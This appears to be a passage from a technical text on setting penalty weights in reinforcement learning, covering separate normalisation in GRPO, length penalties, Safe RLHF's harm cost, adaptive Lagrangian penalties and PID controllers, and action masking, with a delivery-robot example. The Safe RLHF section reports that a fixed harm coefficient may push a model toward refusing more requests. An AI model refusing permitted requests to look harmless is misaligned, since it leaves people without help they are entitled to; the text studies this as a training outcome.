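One fix is to normalise the task reward and each penalty separately before weighting and adding them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposed a version of this after finding that rewards with a large spread have more influence in GRPO. In the example with four answers, a weight of 0.01 would then lower the rule-breaking answer's advantage by 0.023 relative to an otherwise equal answer, and a weight of 1 would lower it by 2.31, whether the other answers were right or wrong.

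In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) test this design and add a final step that rescales the combined advantages over the whole batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. In one experiment, they trained models to call tools, with one reward for the right format and another for the right calls. Over five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, separate normalisation raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation instead gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers.

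In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a correct solution to a mathematics problem and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. Losing this point for a long answer is equivalent to a penalty of 1. They then tried a stricter version that awards the length point only if the solution is also correct. The table shows results on AIME, a mathematics competition, for a model of 7 billion parameters:

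| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Rewards added first | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Rewards normalised separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length point only if correct, added first | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Length point only if correct, normalised separately | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Separate normalisation improved both accuracy and length, but the model still lost accuracy unless the point for length depended on the answer being correct. Liu and colleagues explain that staying short is much easier to learn than solving the problem, so the model learns that first, at the expense of accuracy.

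They also varied the weight on the original length reward. Even with separate normalisation, lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long, and the rate clearly rose on AIME only at 0.25. A designer who halved the penalty would have seen almost no change, as when the delivery robot's penalty is adjusted between two switching points. When the length reward depended on correctness, lowering its weight steadily increased the number of long answers.

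Yan and colleagues go further by comparing tool use only among correct answers. A separate calculation gives a correct answer with $T$ calls a reward of $1/(T+1)$ and gives a wrong answer no reward for using few calls. They report that tool use fell from 98% to 2% while accuracy rose. They also filtered the training data carefully, so the normalisation may not be the only cause. Normalising among so few answers again hides the size of differences. If a group has just two correct answers, with 9 and 10 calls, their efficiency advantages are 1 and −1, the same as for answers with 0 and 10 calls.

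Separate normalisation can also magnify noise, because when all the answers score almost the same on a criterion, it stretches their small differences to the usual range. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) therefore ignores a criterion in any group where the standard deviation of its scores is at most 5% of the possible range.

### Fixed weights in a driving test

Girgis and colleagues trained a model that reads images and text to plan a car's path. The reward combined three rules (cause no collisions, stay on the drivable area, drive in the right direction) with a score for progress and comfort. They tried equal weights, then weights chosen from the model's earlier behaviour, which put 0.8 on the drivable area and only 0.1 or 0.05 on each of the others. The table gives results on difficult real scenes, on scales from 0 to 1:

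| Training | Stays on drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.651 |
| Equal weights, added first | 0.625 | 0.445 |
| Equal weights, normalised separately | 0.661 | 0.490 |
| Chosen weights, added first | 0.643 | 0.463 |
| Chosen weights, normalised separately | 0.765 | 0.623 |
| Limits of 1% and adaptive penalties, normalised separately | 0.928 | 0.774 |

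Moving most of the weight to the drivable area improved that result by about 2 points in a hundred when the rewards were added before being normalised, and by about 10 when they were normalised separately, so the weights had more influence in the second case. All four fixed-weight versions did worse than the model did before this training. They made more progress along the route but broke the rules more often. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights, so better ones may exist.

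Separate normalisation makes a weight's effect more predictable, but the designer still has to find the right weight. In a test on school mathematics problems with a model of 7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues' method produced correct answers 76.8% of the time, with answers averaging 127 tokens. Girgis and colleagues' method, which sets a target for correctness and adjusts the weights to reach it, produced correct answers 88.7% of the time, but its answers were twice as long.

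### Length penalties that change during training

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, let training adjust the length penalty. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. From this they subtract

$$\lambda\,\max\left(0,\;\frac{L}{L_t}-1\right)$$

where $L$ is the answer's length and $L_t$ is the target, and they keep the result between −1 and 1. The penalty is adaptive, with $L_t$ as the limit on the average length. For comparison, they trained the same models with $\lambda$ fixed at its starting value, which was 0.1 for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one. The table gives averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems:

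| Model and target | Original: correct | Original: tokens | Fixed: correct | Fixed: tokens | Adaptive: correct | Adaptive: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% | 15,727 | 31.5% | 6,635 | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% | 19,553 | 73.5% | 15,953 | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% | 19,553 | 69.9% | 12,072 | 70.1% | 12,042 |

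The adaptive penalty did better in the first two cases, and the two penalties were nearly equal in the third. On two general test sets, the fixed penalty was slightly more accurate at the 12,000-token target (71.2% against 70.4%), although its answers were a little longer. Li and colleagues tried only one fixed size per model, so the comparison doesn't show that an adaptive penalty beats a well-tuned fixed one.

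The penalty never affects a wrong answer, which already has the lowest reward allowed. *LEASH* also divides by the group's standard deviation, so $\lambda$ cancels out when every answer in a group is correct, unless a very long answer reaches the lower bound on rewards. When it cancels, reducing $\lambda$ does not weaken the pressure to be short until $\lambda$ reaches zero or is as small as the constant in the denominator.

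This may help explain why the smaller model's answers on the training problems shrank to an average of around 2,000 tokens, half the target, even as $\lambda$ dropped towards zero. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Safe RLHF and the cost of harm

The comparison between fixed and adjusted penalties for language models goes back at least to *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at ICLR in 2024. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences between answers. Previously, a single preference often had to cover both helpfulness and harm. Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge the two separately, then trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict a harm cost, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

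Dai and colleagues trained models with a reward equal to the helpfulness score minus a fixed coefficient $\nu$ times the harm score. They tested seven values of $\nu$, from 0.01 to 100, against a method that adjusts the coefficient during training. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting models' answers with those of the original model. With coefficients of 0.01 and 0.5, training made the model more helpful but less harmless, and with 5, 10 and 100 it did the opposite. Coefficients of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but they report that the improvements were still smaller than those from the adjusted coefficient.

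One possible reason is that harmless answers have a negative cost, so a fixed coefficient keeps rewarding the model for becoming more harmless, for example by refusing more requests. An adjusted coefficient falls once the average cost is low enough.

This is a fairer test of fixed penalties than the one in *LEASH* because it covers seven values instead of one, though the values are widely spaced and the judge was another language model. Over three rounds of the full method, the share of answers that human annotators flagged as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Those rounds also added new training questions designed to provoke harmful answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the adjusted coefficient alone.

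### Different weights and more criteria

Several papers report that moderate changes to weights make little difference. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, compared one fixed set of weights with weights that a judge model wrote for each task. Across three models, the fixed weights were up to 3 points better on safety, and usefulness differed by at most 1 point. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) varied the ratio between two rubric-based rewards from 5:3 to 3:5, and results changed by no more than 1.3%. The ratio changed by less than a factor of three, a narrow range compared with the factor of 100 covered by Roy and colleagues' penalties in the arena.

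Weights had a larger role in other results. When *MetaRubric* (2026) stopped updating both the wording and the weights of its criteria during training, scores fell by 3.2 points on a medical benchmark and by 4.4 on another that uses images. The weights mattered more on the image benchmark. *Focal Reward* (2026) found that fixed weights produced only small gains on the criteria that the model met least often.

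There is much less evidence on the number of criteria. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that trains the same model on rubrics of increasing length while keeping everything else the same. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) shows how extra criteria can distort a score if all have equal weight. In its example, a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. But the example doesn't measure what a model learns from such grades.

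Liu and colleagues' programming experiment comes closest. They first rewarded a model for passing tests and for correct programs within a length limit, then added a third reward for code that runs without errors. The table shows the percentage of answers over the length limit on four test sets:

| Test set | Added first: two rewards | Added first: three rewards | Separate: two rewards | Separate: three rewards |
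|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 5.2 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| CodeContests | 14.2 | 19.3 | 14.3 | 15.8 |
| Codeforces | 18.1 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 13.6 |
| Taco | 11.8 | 14.7 | 10.8 | 10.6 |

The new reward reduced the share of programs with errors on every test set. But when the rewards were added before normalisation, answers broke the length limit more often on three of the four sets, and on Apps the rate more than doubled. When the rewards were normalised separately, the rate rose on two sets and fell on the other two. One would expect this pattern if a new reward weakens an old one through the shared denominator. However, the comparison covers only the step from two rewards to three, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much its results varied between training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

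## Stating a limit and letting training set the penalty

Some of the language-model experiments compared a fixed penalty with an adaptive one, for which the designer states a limit instead of a size. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm measures the violation rate $C_k$, compares it with the limit $d$ and updates the penalty:

$$w_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; w_k + \eta\,(C_k - d)\bigr)$$

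The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the penalty changes. The penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while the agent is under it, but never drops below zero, because a negative penalty would reward violations. Between updates, the agent trains on the penalised reward. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size is zero.

### The delivery robot with an adaptive penalty

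Suppose the lawn's owner accepts 0.5 violations per episode, the penalty starts at 0, and the step size is 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that the robot finds the best policy for the current penalty before each update.

| Updates so far | Penalty | Best policy | Violations | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cross the lawn | 4 | +1.75 |
| 1 | 1.75 | Cut one corner | 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 to 7 | 2.00 to 3.25 | Cut one corner | 1 | +0.25 each time |
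| 8 | 3.50 | Take the footpath | 0.1 | −0.20 |
| 9 | 3.30 | Cut one corner | 1 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 3.55 | Take the footpath | 0.1 | −0.20 |
| 11 | 3.35 | Take the footpath | 0.1 | −0.20 |
| 12 | 3.15 | Cut one corner | 1 | +0.25 |

From then on the penalty stays between 3.15 and 3.55, around the shadow price of 3.33. The pattern repeats every nine updates, and the robot cuts the corner in four of them and takes the footpath in five. This is the same mixture that was best for this limit earlier, and training reached it without anyone having to calculate the shadow price.

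The average comes out right because the penalty is a running total of the violations above the limit, multiplied by the step size. In the first eight rounds the robot commits 11 violations where the limit allows 4. The excess of 7, times 0.5, gives the penalty of 3.5. After $K$ updates, the average excess satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(C_k - d) \;\le\; \frac{w_K - w_0}{\eta K}$$

so if the penalty stays bounded, any average excess shrinks towards zero as training continues.

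The limit therefore holds only on average. No single policy in the table has exactly 0.5 violations, and if training stops when the penalty is 3.30, the owner gets a robot that cuts the corner on every trip, which is twice the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, described earlier, avoids this by continuing to adjust the penalty after training. The lawn is also unprotected at the start, since the robot exceeds the limit in each of the first eight rounds.

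The step size affects how quickly and smoothly the penalty settles, but not the target violation rate. With a step size of 0.05, the penalty takes 110 updates to pass 3.33 and then stays within about 0.03 of it. With a step size of 5, it jumps to 17.5 and takes eight more updates to come back down. With a step size of 20, it jumps straight to 70, and the robot stops leaving the depot until the penalty has fallen back to 50. A robot that is still learning might not recover from this overshoot.

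If the limit is zero, the excess can never be negative, so the penalty can never fall. While the robot uses the footpath, its accidents add 0.05 to the penalty at each update. After about 930 more updates, the penalty passes 50 and the robot stays at the depot for good. A designer who can accept an occasional accident has to set the limit above zero.

With several rules, each has its own limit and penalty, and one batch of experience updates all the penalties. In the cycle lane example, a new penalty of 2 for using the lane sent the robot back across the lawn, where the grass penalty was 0.5. If both limits are 0.5, a single update raises the grass penalty to 2.25 and lowers the lane penalty to 1.75, so the designer doesn't have to discover that the old grass penalty has stopped working.

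### Five rules at once

Roy and colleagues tried this in the Ubisoft arena, where their search over three fixed penalties had found no good combination. They kept the three earlier limits and added two more, so the agent could spend at most 40% of its steps off the ground and at most 1% above the speed limit.

The algorithm adjusted the penalties every 2,000 steps, using these rates as measured over those steps. Updating more often would have meant reusing experience from older versions of the policy, which made the penalties overshoot in preliminary tests. Even 2,000 steps give only a rough measurement. An agent exactly at a 1% limit would commit 20 violations on average, but the count would typically vary by four or five either way if violations were independent. Time in lava probably varies more, since an agent that steps in may need several steps to get out. The step size for adjusting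 the penalties has to be small enough for these errors to average out.

To rescale the weights, as mentioned earlier, the algorithm adjusts a number $z_k$ for each rule and converts it into a weight:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $a_0$ is a constant, and the task reward gets the remaining weight, $\lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k$. In units of task return, the penalty for rule $k$ is $\lambda_k/\lambda_0 = e^{z_k - a_0}$, which can still grow as large as needed. If each of the five rules needs a penalty of 10, the task reward gets 1/51 of the total weight, or about 2%.

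Roy and colleagues tested the rescaling by giving the agent a rule it couldn't obey, never to touch the ground, and replacing that rule with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. Training stayed stable with rescaling, but without it the penalty kept growing, the agent's estimates of future rewards diverged and its performance collapsed. Ramirez and colleagues note that a penalty that never stops growing is a useful warning, because it often means the agent can't meet the limit.

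With any one of the five rules alone, agents learned in 3 million steps to reach the goal and keep the rule. With all five, agents trained for 10 million steps learned to keep every rule but failed the task completely. They had settled into a trivial behaviour that satisfied the limits, and almost any change to that behaviour broke a rule before it earned any reward.

Oversized fixed penalties can cause the same passivity, so stating limits did not remove the problem. A policy that followed the rules and reached the goal existed, but training did not find it.

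The requirement to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes fixed this by treating the task as one more rule. The weight on success now rises while the agent falls short of that rate. In a second version, the algorithm also applies this weight to the ordinary task reward whenever the weight is larger than $\lambda_0$. This helps because the ordinary reward includes small amounts for progress, whereas the success signal stays at zero until the agent reaches the goal. Both versions worked, but agents learned the task much faster with the second.

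A designer could not get the same effect by raising the task reward by a fixed factor. Multiplying it by 10 is equivalent to dividing every penalty by 10, and the grid search had already varied the penalties over a hundredfold range. The benefit probably comes from giving the task a large weight while the agent is learning to reach the goal, then giving the rules more weight afterwards.

The repair requires the designer to know what success rate is achievable. If 99% can't be reached within the other limits, the weight on success keeps growing and the rules count for less. In a much larger simulated world with buildings, uneven terrain and jump pads, Roy and colleagues required only 80% success, while tightening the lava limit to 0.1%. With four rules and up to 50 million training steps, the agent completed the task within the limits.

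Five runs of 10 million steps total 50 million steps, about a twentieth of what the search over three fixed penalties used. But each run was longer than those in the search, so fixed penalties might also have succeeded with equally long training.

### Matching the best fixed size

Spoor and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed penalties more closely on the four navigation tasks described earlier, with a cost limit of 25. The adaptive penalty matched the best fixed size on circling and reaching goals, and it earned more on pressing buttons and pushing a box.

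The adaptive penalty started near zero, so the agents first learned the task while mostly ignoring the rule, then learned to violate it less. Agents with the fixed penalty were cautious throughout and improved more slowly. In box-pushing, the agents were still improving when training ended, so part of the adaptive penalty's advantage there may be faster learning rather than a better final policy. Learning the task first also means most of the damage happens early in training, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot.

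In longer runs, the penalty oscillated. Because it is a running total, it keeps rising until violations fall back to the limit, so it is largest just when the agent no longer needs it. The agent then becomes more careful than necessary, the penalty shrinks, and violations rise above the limit again.

A common remedy, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020, borrows a controller from engineering:

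$$w_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,e_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,D_k\bigr)$$

Here $e_k = C_k - d$ is the current excess, $I_k$ is its running total, and $D_k$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The term in $I_k$ behaves like the simple rule. The term in $e_k$ disappears as soon as the agent is back at the limit, and the term in $D_k$ raises the penalty while the cost is climbing, even before it crosses the limit. The designer now has to choose three settings instead of one.

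Spoor and colleagues compared this controller with the simple rule, using six runs of each. The table shows the best return an agent earned while within the limit, and how much of the training after it first reached the limit it spent above it:

| Task | Simple rule: best return | Simple rule: time over limit | Controller: best return | Controller: time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
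| Reaching goals | 18.76 | 47.3% | – | – |
| Pressing buttons | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Pushing a box | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The delivery robot is over its limit in four rounds out of nine and still averages exactly 0.5 violations, so being over the limit almost half the time isn't alarming in itself. The controller made the penalty steadier on every task but clearly reduced the time over the limit on only two. In the goal-reaching task, violations never fell to the limit.

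Spoor and colleagues conclude that the controller is very sensitive to its settings, but they tested only one combination, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ at 0.0001 and $K_D$ at zero. That combination seems to raise the penalty very slowly. By the formula, a cost 25 above the limit adds only 0.0025 to the running-total term at each update, so raising the penalty by 1 takes 400 updates. If there is one update per batch of 20,000 steps, that is 8 million steps. The simple rule, with a step size of 0.035, would add 0.875 in one update. The failure on reaching goals may therefore be due more to these settings than to controllers in general.

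Because the policy keeps changing during training, one suggestion is to deploy the best policy found instead of the last one. This is sensible, but a policy picked from many noisy measurements may have scored well by chance, so the designer should test it again on new episodes before trusting its violation rate.

### Controller settings with several rules

Adding rules may make the controller harder to tune. Lim and Yoo trained a simulated ball to roll around a circle while staying inside a boundary, below a maximum speed and above a minimum speed. They tried 30 combinations of the controller's three settings, with five runs each. Only a narrow range of settings, such as $K_I = 0.001$, kept the violation rates fairly steady near their limits. Stooke and colleagues had reported that the controller was robust with a single rule, but Lim and Yoo suggest that this robustness weakens when several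 rules act on the same policy.

Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between two papers with different tasks. They report no runs of the ball with each rule alone, so the difficulty may come from keeping the ball's speed within a range rather than from the number of rules. They also averaged all the runs that shared one setting, which can hide a good combination among bad ones. If their explanation is right, an adaptive penalty doesn't fully remove the tuning problem. And if each rule needed its own settings, a designer with ten rules would have 30 numbers to choose.

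Lim and Yoo propose LOCU as an alternative that doesn't build up penalties over time. At each update, it estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the return and each violation rate. It then looks for the change that, by those estimates, raises the return most while keeping every violation rate within its limit. It can leave out rules whose limits such a small change could not break. If the agent is already over some limits, the update first tries to reduce those violations without increasing violations of the other rules.

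LOCU kept a simulated ball, car and drone within two limits each. For the ball and the drone, it earned the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limits. In another test, a two-legged robot had to reach goals under six rules. Lim and Yoo then added two looser copies of each rule, making 18. The return hardly changed, and the robot finished within every limit. By the end of training, only about five of the 18 rules affected a typical update.

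This is encouraging for long lists of overlapping rules, but it concerns only the stability of the calculation. It doesn't show that an agent can learn 18 different rules, because a looser copy of a rule forbids nothing that the original allows. The robot's problem was therefore no harder with 18 rules than with six. LOCU's estimates are also reliable only for small changes, and it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy overall.

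### The case for stating limits

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a step size is much easier to choose than a penalty. In their experiment with the classifier described earlier, none of 20 fixed penalties brought it within one percentage point of its 70% target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adaptive penalty, 15 did. The five that failed were zero, which never changes the penalty, and the four smallest nonzero values, which raised it too slowly to reach the target before training ended.

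The score of 15 to 0 isn't quite a fair comparison, because a step size and a penalty measure different things, so testing the same list of numbers for both may favor one. How the misses happened is more informative. When the step size was too small, the classifier was still moving toward the right answer and longer training would have helped, whereas with a fixed penalty of the wrong size, longer training only brings the classifier closer to the wrong answer.

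The successful runs ended with almost the same penalty, about 1.83, although their step sizes ranged from 0.002 to 100. That value lies in the gap where a finer search over fixed penalties might have succeeded, so a designer who prefers a fixed penalty could use one adaptive run to find a good candidate.

This was an easy problem for an adaptive penalty. The classifier was linear, and every update used all 400 data points, so the measured probability had no noise. A reinforcement-learning agent's violation rate is estimated from a limited batch of experience, and the results with several rules suggest that the settings then need to be chosen more carefully.

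An adaptive penalty can also reach some solutions that no fixed penalty selects. In the cosine example, Ramirez and colleagues found the right point at every limit they tried. The simple update rule either oscillated or got stuck at an end, so they needed a controller with a strong term for the current excess. That term has the same effect as adding a penalty on the square of the excess, which makes the wanted point a local optimum.

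Adaptive penalties add little computation. In the reported timings, they lengthened training by 5% for the classifier and by under 2% for the sparse neural network. A constrained method can also reach that network's target in one run instead of seven.

Ramirez and colleagues' other main argument is about accountability. A finished system either meets a stated limit or doesn't, so other people can check it. They give the example of a team that is supposed to keep a classifier's fairness gap at zero, accepts a small gap in return for accuracy, and then reports only the accuracy.

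That is a strong argument for writing the limit down, but a weaker one against fixed penalties. A team can publish a limit of 1%, train with a fixed penalty and test the finished agent against the limit. The check is as strict as it would be with an adaptive penalty. With an adaptive penalty, though, the training algorithm needs the limit as an input, so nobody can start training without choosing one. The limit also stays valid after changes that make a penalty out of date. When roadworks raised the penalty that the delivery robot needed, the owner's limit of 0.5 stayed the same.

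Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that the remedies add their own settings. They reply that this is a reason to develop better constrained methods, since a fixed penalty only moves the difficulty into choosing its size. That seems right in the long run, but it is less help to a designer who has to train an agent now. If a fixed penalty produces a policy that passes the test and the adaptive one keeps oscillating, the designer should use the policy from the fixed penalty.

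They also concede that an agent can meet a limit in training and exceed it in use. Fixed penalties offer no better protection against this. With either method, the designer needs to test the agent under conditions that were absent from training.

### When a fixed penalty is the better choice

A fixed penalty is the right choice when violations have a known price. Suppose the lawn's owner charges 2 per violation for repairs instead of setting a limit. With a penalty of 2, cutting the corner scores 6, taking the footpath 4.8 and crossing the lawn 2, so the robot should cut the corner. A limit of 0.5 would make the robot give up 3.33 of task return to avoid each violation, which does only 2 worth of damage. Ramirez and colleagues also accept penalties on rough proxies that have no clear threshold.

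Adaptive penalties also add little when the limit is zero and the agent can do the task without violations, because any large enough fixed penalty will work. The designer may as well start with a large fixed penalty and check that the agent still learns.

Adaptive penalties also work less well when violations are very rare. If the limit is one violation in 100,000 steps and the algorithm measures 2,000 steps at a time, an agent exactly at the limit has no violations in 98% of its batches. Nearly all the other batches contain one violation, which gives a measured rate of 50 times the limit. The algorithm would have to average over far more experience or use a tiny step size when updating the penalty. A fixed penalty doesn't depend on this measurement during training, but the designer still needs a long test afterwards to check whether the agent is within the limit.

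A fixed penalty of about the right size also discourages violations from the first step of training, whereas an adaptive penalty that starts at zero does not. A designer who has a good estimate, perhaps from a similar robot, can start the adaptive penalty at that value instead. Ramirez and colleagues regard any starting value above zero as a guess that later updates can correct.

### Ruling out actions instead of penalising them

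For some rules, the designer can do without a penalty by preventing the agent from taking forbidden actions. If the agent chooses from a list, masking removes the forbidden actions before it chooses. If its actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, projection replaces each forbidden action $a$ with the nearest permitted one:

$$a' = \arg\min_{b \,\in\, \mathcal{A}(s)} \lVert b - a\rVert^2$$

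where $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the set of permitted actions in state $s$. The robot could have a mask that removes every move onto the grass. It would then never cut the corner on purpose, however much return that would earn, and the rule would apply during training as well as afterwards. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing requirements directly in this general way whenever the problem has enough structure to allow it.

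Both techniques require knowing which actions would break the rule before the agent acts, whereas a penalty requires only a way to detect violations. For a rule about where the robot may drive, a map is enough, though the robot can still slip onto the grass if its wheels don't move as commanded. A rule against collisions requires predicting how other people will move, and errors in that prediction weaken the protection. Projection can still work well with an imperfect prediction, as it did for comfort in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

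Masking and projection suit rules that the agent must keep at every step. They can't easily express a limit such as 0.5 violations per episode, which depends on what the agent does over many episodes. Because they don't assign penalty sizes, one rule can't outweigh another, and adding a rule doesn't weaken the existing ones. But each new rule shrinks the set of permitted actions, and the designer has to make sure that at least one safe action always remains. If the footpath and the corner are closed, a robot barred from both the grass and the cycle lane can only wait at the depot.
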